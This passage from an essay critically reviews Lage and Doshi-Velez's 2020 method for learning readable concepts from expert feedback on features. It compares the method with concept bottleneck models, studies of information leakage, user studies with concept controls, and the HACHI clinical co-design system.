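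The psychiatrist said most decisions were "almost instantaneous because it fits a mental model". For anxiety, the program sensibly proposed lorazepam after the psychiatrist had accepted the related drug clonazepam. For insomnia, it made many irrelevant proposals, including a code for skin discolouration, but the psychiatrist expected some exploration and didn't mind.

The hard cases were features that are clearly associated with a concept but may not be "close enough" to belong to it, such as group psychotherapy for anxiety and type II diabetes for overweight. The psychiatrist accepted two diabetes codes and a glucose test as part of the overweight concept, so a thin patient who has had a single glucose test counts as overweight.

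The same paper's simulations used a written list for overweight, which Lage and Doshi-Velez had prepared with advice from a psychiatrist. That list contains obesity, morbid obesity, abnormal weight gain and two codes for nutrition therapy. It shares only the seed, an obesity code, with the real psychiatrist's list, so a simulated user would have rejected all five features that the real psychiatrist added. But for insomnia and anxiety, everything on the psychiatrist's list is also on the written one. The simulated user therefore seems to be a good stand-in only when a concept is clearly defined.

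The session involved only one person and thirty proposals, too few to show how common such cases are. The paper reports no timings, and its only accuracy figures for the session are on the training data. Lage and Doshi-Velez present the session as a qualitative study and say that users may need coaching on how strict to be.

### Problems with the design

The simulations favour the method because the reference concepts have the same form as the ones it learns. It only has to find items on a list, while the active-learning rival has to infer the list from ten labelled cases and the seed. Lage and Doshi-Velez defend the form as a simplified version of how medical researchers define conditions. One of the rules they cite, by Castro and colleagues, identifies bipolar disorder. *Development and multi-site external validation of a generalizable risk prediction model* describes the rule as requiring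 at least two diagnosis codes four or more weeks apart and at least two relevant medications within a year. A list on which any one code is enough can't express that rule. When clinicians interviewed patients the rule had picked out, they confirmed the diagnosis in about 80% of them. Since even this stricter rule was sometimes wrong, high agreement with a written list doesn't show that the patients have the condition.

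Lage screened the seeds and wrote the lists, with expert input for the patient data, so the lists are largely one person's judgement. For example, "friendly" is listed under ambiance, not service. The list for female gender includes diagnosis code 721.0, arthritis of the neck, probably because its name contains "cervical", and the simulated user accepts that code.

For the gender concept, Lage and Doshi-Velez removed the recorded gender from the data so that the method would have to rely on other codes. They could have checked the list against the recorded gender to see how many women it misses, but neither paper reports this.

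Concept accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing how common each concept is, which the December paper doesn't report. If 80% of restaurants have a concept, a program that always answers "present" scores 0.8. As a rough calculation, suppose each restaurant word occurred independently in 10% of restaurants, the minimum. Then about 91% of restaurants would have at least one of the 23 service words, 81% an ambiance word and 61% a texture word. Always answering "present" would score 0.78 on average, better than the method's 0.707. In real reviews the words cluster together, which lowers these shares, but many words are more common than 10%, which raises them.

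Concepts that score below that baseline could still be useful. *When Do Language-Grounded Explanations Help?* (2026) describes a model for recognising pain in sheep's faces that scored 0.801 on its concepts, while always giving the most common answer would have scored 0.869. But the model detected the signs of pain, which a vet needs to know about, several times as often. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) calls plain accuracy unsuitable for concepts that are rare or otherwise unbalanced, and uses a measure that compares how the model ranks cases with and without the concept. The most informative number for Lage and Doshi-Velez's method would be the share of true cases it finds, because the method raises no false alarms in these tests.

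The simulated user never errs, but real people do. In a study by Raghavan and colleagues, only 58% of the words that participants marked as relevant were among the twenty most useful. Those participants were judging whether a word separates two classes, so the figure isn't an error rate for questions about concepts. But a mistake could have a large effect under the any-one rule, because a single wrongly accepted code assigns the concept to every patient with that code. Lage and Doshi-Velez acknowledge that they "did not test it extensively with users".

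The comparison with active learning also counts one answer about a feature the same as one label for a case. This favours active learning in terms of effort, because labelling a case takes much longer. But ten labels are very few for a classifier with hundreds of features to choose from. The published results stop at ten, so they don't show how many labels active learning would need to catch up, or whether a clinic that already had a few hundred labelled charts would gain anything from asking about features.

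## How does the approach compare with concept bottleneck models and later human feedback?

A concept bottleneck model and the 2020 method both predict from concepts, but they differ in how the concepts are formed and what a person can do to them.

| | Koh and colleagues | Lage and Doshi-Velez |
|---|---|---|
| What people supply | The value of every concept for each training case | A yes or no for each proposed feature |
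| Rule for a concept | Layers of a neural network | A list of features |
| What people can correct | One concept for one case, after training | The list, and so every case, during training |
| Suitable data | Images | Counts of words or codes |

Koh and colleagues distinguish their models from feature engineering, in which people write functions by hand to compute useful quantities from the raw input. Lage and Doshi-Velez's method is closer to feature engineering than to a bottleneck model, because the user gets a rule they could have written themselves and the program helps by suggesting what to add next.

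Asking people which features belong to a concept works only if each feature means something on its own. A psychiatrist can judge whether lorazepam belongs to the concept "anxiety", but nobody can judge whether one pixel belongs to "bone spur". A radiologist can judge a whole x-ray, so for images it makes sense to ask about cases instead. The choice between the two designs therefore depends mostly on the type of data.

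Even in text, some concepts, such as the correctness of an answer, can't be defined by a list of words. *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* (2025) uses concepts such as correctness and helpfulness in models that score AI answers by how much people would prefer them. The method still needs labels on individual cases, but it reduces the effort by requesting the labels predicted to be most informative.

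### Correcting a case or correcting a rule

Suppose a model counts a patient as anxious because they received lorazepam, but they were given it only as a sedative before a scan. In a bottleneck model, a doctor can set anxiety to 0 for that patient without changing it for anyone else. In the 2020 method, removing lorazepam from the list for anxiety would also affect every patient whose only recorded sign of anxiety is that drug.

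Systematic mistakes are easier to fix in a list. If a bone-spur unit reacts to a mark that one hospital prints on its x-rays, a doctor has to correct one image after another, or someone has to retrain the network. Fixing a wrong word on a list only requires deleting it and refitting a few weights.

The 2020 model could also let people correct single cases. For example, switching off anxiety in the psychiatrist's model would divide a patient's odds by 1.80. Neither 2020 paper tests such corrections.

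*Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (Chauhan, Tiwari and colleagues, 2023) describes a method in which a person answers questions about concepts in the case at hand. The method selects concepts whose predicted values are uncertain and that strongly affect the final prediction. With five questions, accuracy on bird photographs and chest x-rays was 5–10% higher than with competing methods. But each answer helps with only one case, so someone has to keep answering for as long as the model is in use.

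### Information leakage

A concept in a bottleneck model can match its labels well and still carry unrelated information. Lage and Doshi-Velez studied this problem the following year with three colleagues in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark et al., 2021). They took images of handwritten digits, removed every four and five, and trained a network on the concepts "is 4" and "is 5". Both concepts were false for every remaining image, so their true values could not help to tell odd digits from even ones. Yet a second network using only the first network's outputs did so with 69% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

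This is possible because the first network outputs probabilities. The probability for "is 4" depends on how far an image lies from the network's boundary between fours and everything else. Images that look more like a four get higher values, so they carry information about the shape of the digit. Mahinpei and colleagues had trained the concept network first, without reference to odd and even, so joint training was not the cause.

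They also tested what happens when a concept is missing. Each case in their artificial data had three independent numbers, x, y and z, and the outcome was 1 if at least two were positive. They jointly trained a bottleneck model with only two concepts, "x is positive" and "y is positive". It reached an AUC of 0.999, which is the chance that the model ranks a random case with outcome 1 above a random case with outcome 0.

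A network given the true values of the two concepts scored 0.875, the best possible score with that information. If x and y have the same sign, they determine the outcome. If their signs differ, the outcome depends on z. The signs differ in half of the positive cases and half of the negative ones, so a quarter of all comparisons between a positive and a negative case can only be guessed, and 1 − ¼ × ½ = 0.875.

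The bottleneck model did better because its units for x and y also carried information about z. Either unit alone predicted the sign of z with an AUC of about 0.75, where 0.5 is chance. Mahinpei and colleagues tried adding a spare unit for the missing concept, but it didn't reliably learn z.

Leakage makes the weights in f misleading. Mahinpei and colleagues point out that the predicted probability of "increased tremors" may be a strong sign of Parkinson's disease in a model even if tremors and the disease are not strongly correlated in the data. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. If the right treatment depends on whether the cancer has spread, the model may encode signs of spread in its value for the grade. A doctor who corrects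 the grade could then change the recommendation for a reason unrelated to the grade.

### Do readable yes/no concepts avoid leakage?

Neither 2020 paper measures leakage, but the form of the model implies some limits on it. The result with the missing fours and fives could not occur, because if no case contains any feature on a concept's list, the concept is 0 for everyone and gives f no information. There is also little room for extra information, because four yes/no concepts sort patients into at most 16 groups and f must give everyone in a group the same probability.

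Parisini and colleagues hold that "hard" bottleneck models have no leakage by definition. They mean models that pass only 0 or 1 to the prediction function and learn their concepts independently of the task. The 2020 method also passes only 0 or 1, but it chooses which features to propose partly by how much they improve the final prediction. The user can reject a feature but has no say over relevant features the program never proposes.

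This allows a kind of leakage through omission. Parisini and colleagues define leakage as a learned concept carrying more information about the outcome than the true concept does. In the December tests on restaurants, the partial lists that the method learned always predicted better than the complete reference lists. If accuracy is a fair proxy for information, the learned concepts leaked by this definition. The user can at least see that a service concept consisting only of "reservation" is incomplete, whereas nobody can tell what else the "is 4" probability contains.

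Mahinpei and colleagues also warn against relying on yes/no values as a fix. They drew random boundaries through the space of pixel values and treated the side each image fell on as a "concept", so the concepts had no meaning. They then predicted whether digits were odd or even, using either the exact yes/no values or a network's probabilities for them.

| Number of random concepts | Accuracy with yes/no values | Accuracy with probabilities |
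|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 5 | 72.2% | 80.6% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

The yes/no values here are exact, so they contain nothing beyond the "concepts". But a few arbitrary facts about an image are evidently enough to predict a lot. High downstream accuracy in the 2020 method is therefore no evidence that the concepts mean what the user thinks they mean, and the user has to judge that from the lists.

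Mahinpei and colleagues recommend that experts supervise how concepts are defined, to make the relationship between inputs and concepts clearer. Lage and Doshi-Velez's 2020 method does much the same, although Mahinpei and colleagues cite neither 2020 paper.

### The case for some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, objects to treating all leakage as a fault. Concept sets in practice are usually incomplete, because labels are expensive and it is hard to know in advance every concept a task will need. A model limited to those concepts will then be inaccurate.

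Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage "benign" if the model's internal values preserve the information about the outcome that the concepts lack, and the information about each concept stays in a part that an intervention can change. Espinosa Zarlenga encourages this by adding a training penalty for wrong predictions made after every concept has been set to its true value.

The main test used bird photographs with only 22 concepts. One model had 500 additional units with no assigned meaning. With the penalty, it identified 73.3% of the birds correctly, compared with 47.6% for a model designed to avoid leakage. Its concepts were about as accurate as the non-leaky model's, and it also did better when given corrected concepts. On average, 4.3 of its five largest weights for a species were the same as in the non-leaky model, compared with 4.5 between two training runs of the non-leaky model. Without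 the penalty, the overlap was 2.0, and several leaky models gained nothing from corrections.

This is good evidence that leakage need not spoil interventions. I would not extend it to explanation.

Espinosa Zarlenga points out that a non-leaky model with missing concepts can't fully explain its predictions either. But its predictions depend only on its concepts, so a user can account for them completely, even when the concepts fail to explain the outcome and the predictions are wrong. The user can no longer do this when 500 unlabelled units also contribute to the prediction.

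The 2020 method uses the strict approach in this dispute and loses accuracy as a result. Three or four concepts surely don't fully explain why a restaurant gets good ratings or a patient gets an antipsychotic.

A compromise in the spirit of Espinosa Zarlenga's proposal would keep the approved lists and give f a few raw codes as separate inputs. Users could still read every weight, though a weight for lorazepam would probably take some of the weight from anxiety. Neither 2020 paper tries this. Lage and Doshi-Velez suggest allowing more flexible concept definitions or starting with more predictive concepts.

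### What people do with concepts

Koh and colleagues simulated their interventions, and Lage and Doshi-Velez simulated nearly all their users. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026), Bogani, Debole and colleagues tested 705 people in two studies. In one, 363 participants judged whether emails were fraudulent, and in the other, 342 tried to tell two species of sparrow apart in photographs. Each person classified ten items, and the model was right about eight of them.

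The researchers randomly assigned participants to four levels of support. Those given concepts saw six, such as "time pressure" for emails and "striped chest" for sparrows.

| Support | Accuracy on emails | Accuracy on sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| The model's label | 81% | 79% |
| Label and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Label and concepts that users could change | 83% | 83% |

In both studies, people who saw concepts did significantly better than people without help, but overall they did not do significantly better than people who saw only the label. In the sparrow study, they did better than the label-only group once the researchers excluded the 30 of 86 participants who had never changed a concept. The remaining participants scored 86%.

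That difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.049), and people who try the controls may be more careful to begin with. Bogani and colleagues reply that the same exclusion made no difference in the email study, where 31 of 87 participants never changed a concept. This is evidence that motivation isn't the whole explanation, but a study that randomly assigned people to use the controls would be more convincing.

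The email study found one benefit of showing concepts. When the model was wrong, people who saw fixed concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the model's label.

Participants mostly used the controls sensibly. In the sparrow study, they changed 33% of the wrong concept values and 5% of the correct ones. For emails, the figures were 22% and 9%, perhaps because people can reasonably disagree about whether an email conveys time pressure. The psychiatrist had similar trouble deciding what belonged to "overweight", so vague concepts are probably a problem for questions about features too.

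Participants in these studies could change a concept's value but not see how the model had reached it, so the studies don't test readable definitions. They do show a weakness of case labels. The bird dataset assigns attributes by species, so a bird photographed from behind can have the label "striped chest" even though its chest isn't visible. Bogani and colleagues had to select suitable photographs and check the labels by hand.

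### Clinicians and a language model

Feng, Kothari and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Co-design for Clinical Prediction Models*, involve people more broadly. In their system, HACHI, a concept is a yes/no question about a patient's clinical notes. A large language model extracts key phrases from the notes, and a regression finds the phrases associated with the outcome. The language model turns those phrases into candidate questions and answers them for every patient. The program keeps a candidate question if it improves a simple logistic regression.

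As in the 2020 method, a program searches for predictive candidates and people judge them. But the clinicians criticise the whole model in their own words instead of accepting or rejecting features one by one. Data scientists then turn the criticism into new instructions, different data or changes to the code.

One team used HACHI to predict which children with a head injury would be diagnosed with traumatic brain injury. The first model had five concepts and an AUC of 0.92. One concept was "brain bleed", which doctors typically know about only after a CT scan, but the model was supposed to help decide who needed a scan. The team found that many children had arrived from other hospitals with a diagnosis already in their notes. This is *data leakage*, where the training data contain information that would not be available when the model is used. It differs from information leakage within a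 concept.

The team removed the affected patients and went through three more rounds. In the second model, a normal score on a test of consciousness raised the predicted risk, so the team required each weight's direction to be clinically plausible. The third model had an AUC of 0.93 at one hospital but 0.71 at the other. After the team gave both hospitals equal weight, the lower AUC rose to 0.80.

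HACHI's final AUC was 0.91, compared with 0.88 for a model built from a list of risk factors drawn up once. The researchers compiled that list from an earlier study and an AI tool to approximate what an expert might write, so they did not test HACHI against a clinician's own list. The rounds of feedback slightly lowered the overall AUC. They mainly helped by removing an error that had inflated the first score and by making the model work better at the second hospital.

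The score did rise for a second team, which predicted kidney injury after surgery, from 0.60 to 0.73 over three rounds. The clinicians had noticed that the instructions covered only the patient and left out the type of operation. On patients from a later period, the final model scored 0.76, compared with 0.67 for a one-time list. Each round took the teams one or two hours of review. Feng and colleagues tested both models only on past records.

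The 2020 method would probably not have caught the "brain bleed" problem. A clinician asked whether a brain bleed belongs to a concept such as "serious head injury" would rightly say yes. The question doesn't prompt clinicians to consider when the information became available, although they might notice the problem when reading the finished list.

On the other hand, HACHI's definitions are less transparent. People can read the question, but a language model decides the answer from the notes, so g is partly a black box again. Feng and colleagues suggest reducing this problem by having clinicians answer the questions themselves when they use the finished model. In *More Than "Means to an End"* (2026), Sivaraman, Vossler and colleagues, who include members of the HACHI team, note that users can change the general instructions but can't directly edit a concept's definition, though doing so might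 allow more precise feedback. The 2020 method gives users that kind of control over individual features.

### How later work cites the 2020 method

Feng and colleagues cite the December 2020 paper only in a group of five references on using human feedback to improve machine-learning models, which doesn't establish that they built on it. They name BC-LLM, in which a language model proposes and revises concepts without people, as the system most closely related to HACHI.

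*What's in the Bottle?*, a survey by Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), cites Lage and Doshi-Velez alongside Koh and colleagues as a source for concept bottleneck models. This is a loose description, because Lage and Doshi-Velez's 2020 method has little in common with those models beyond the two stages.
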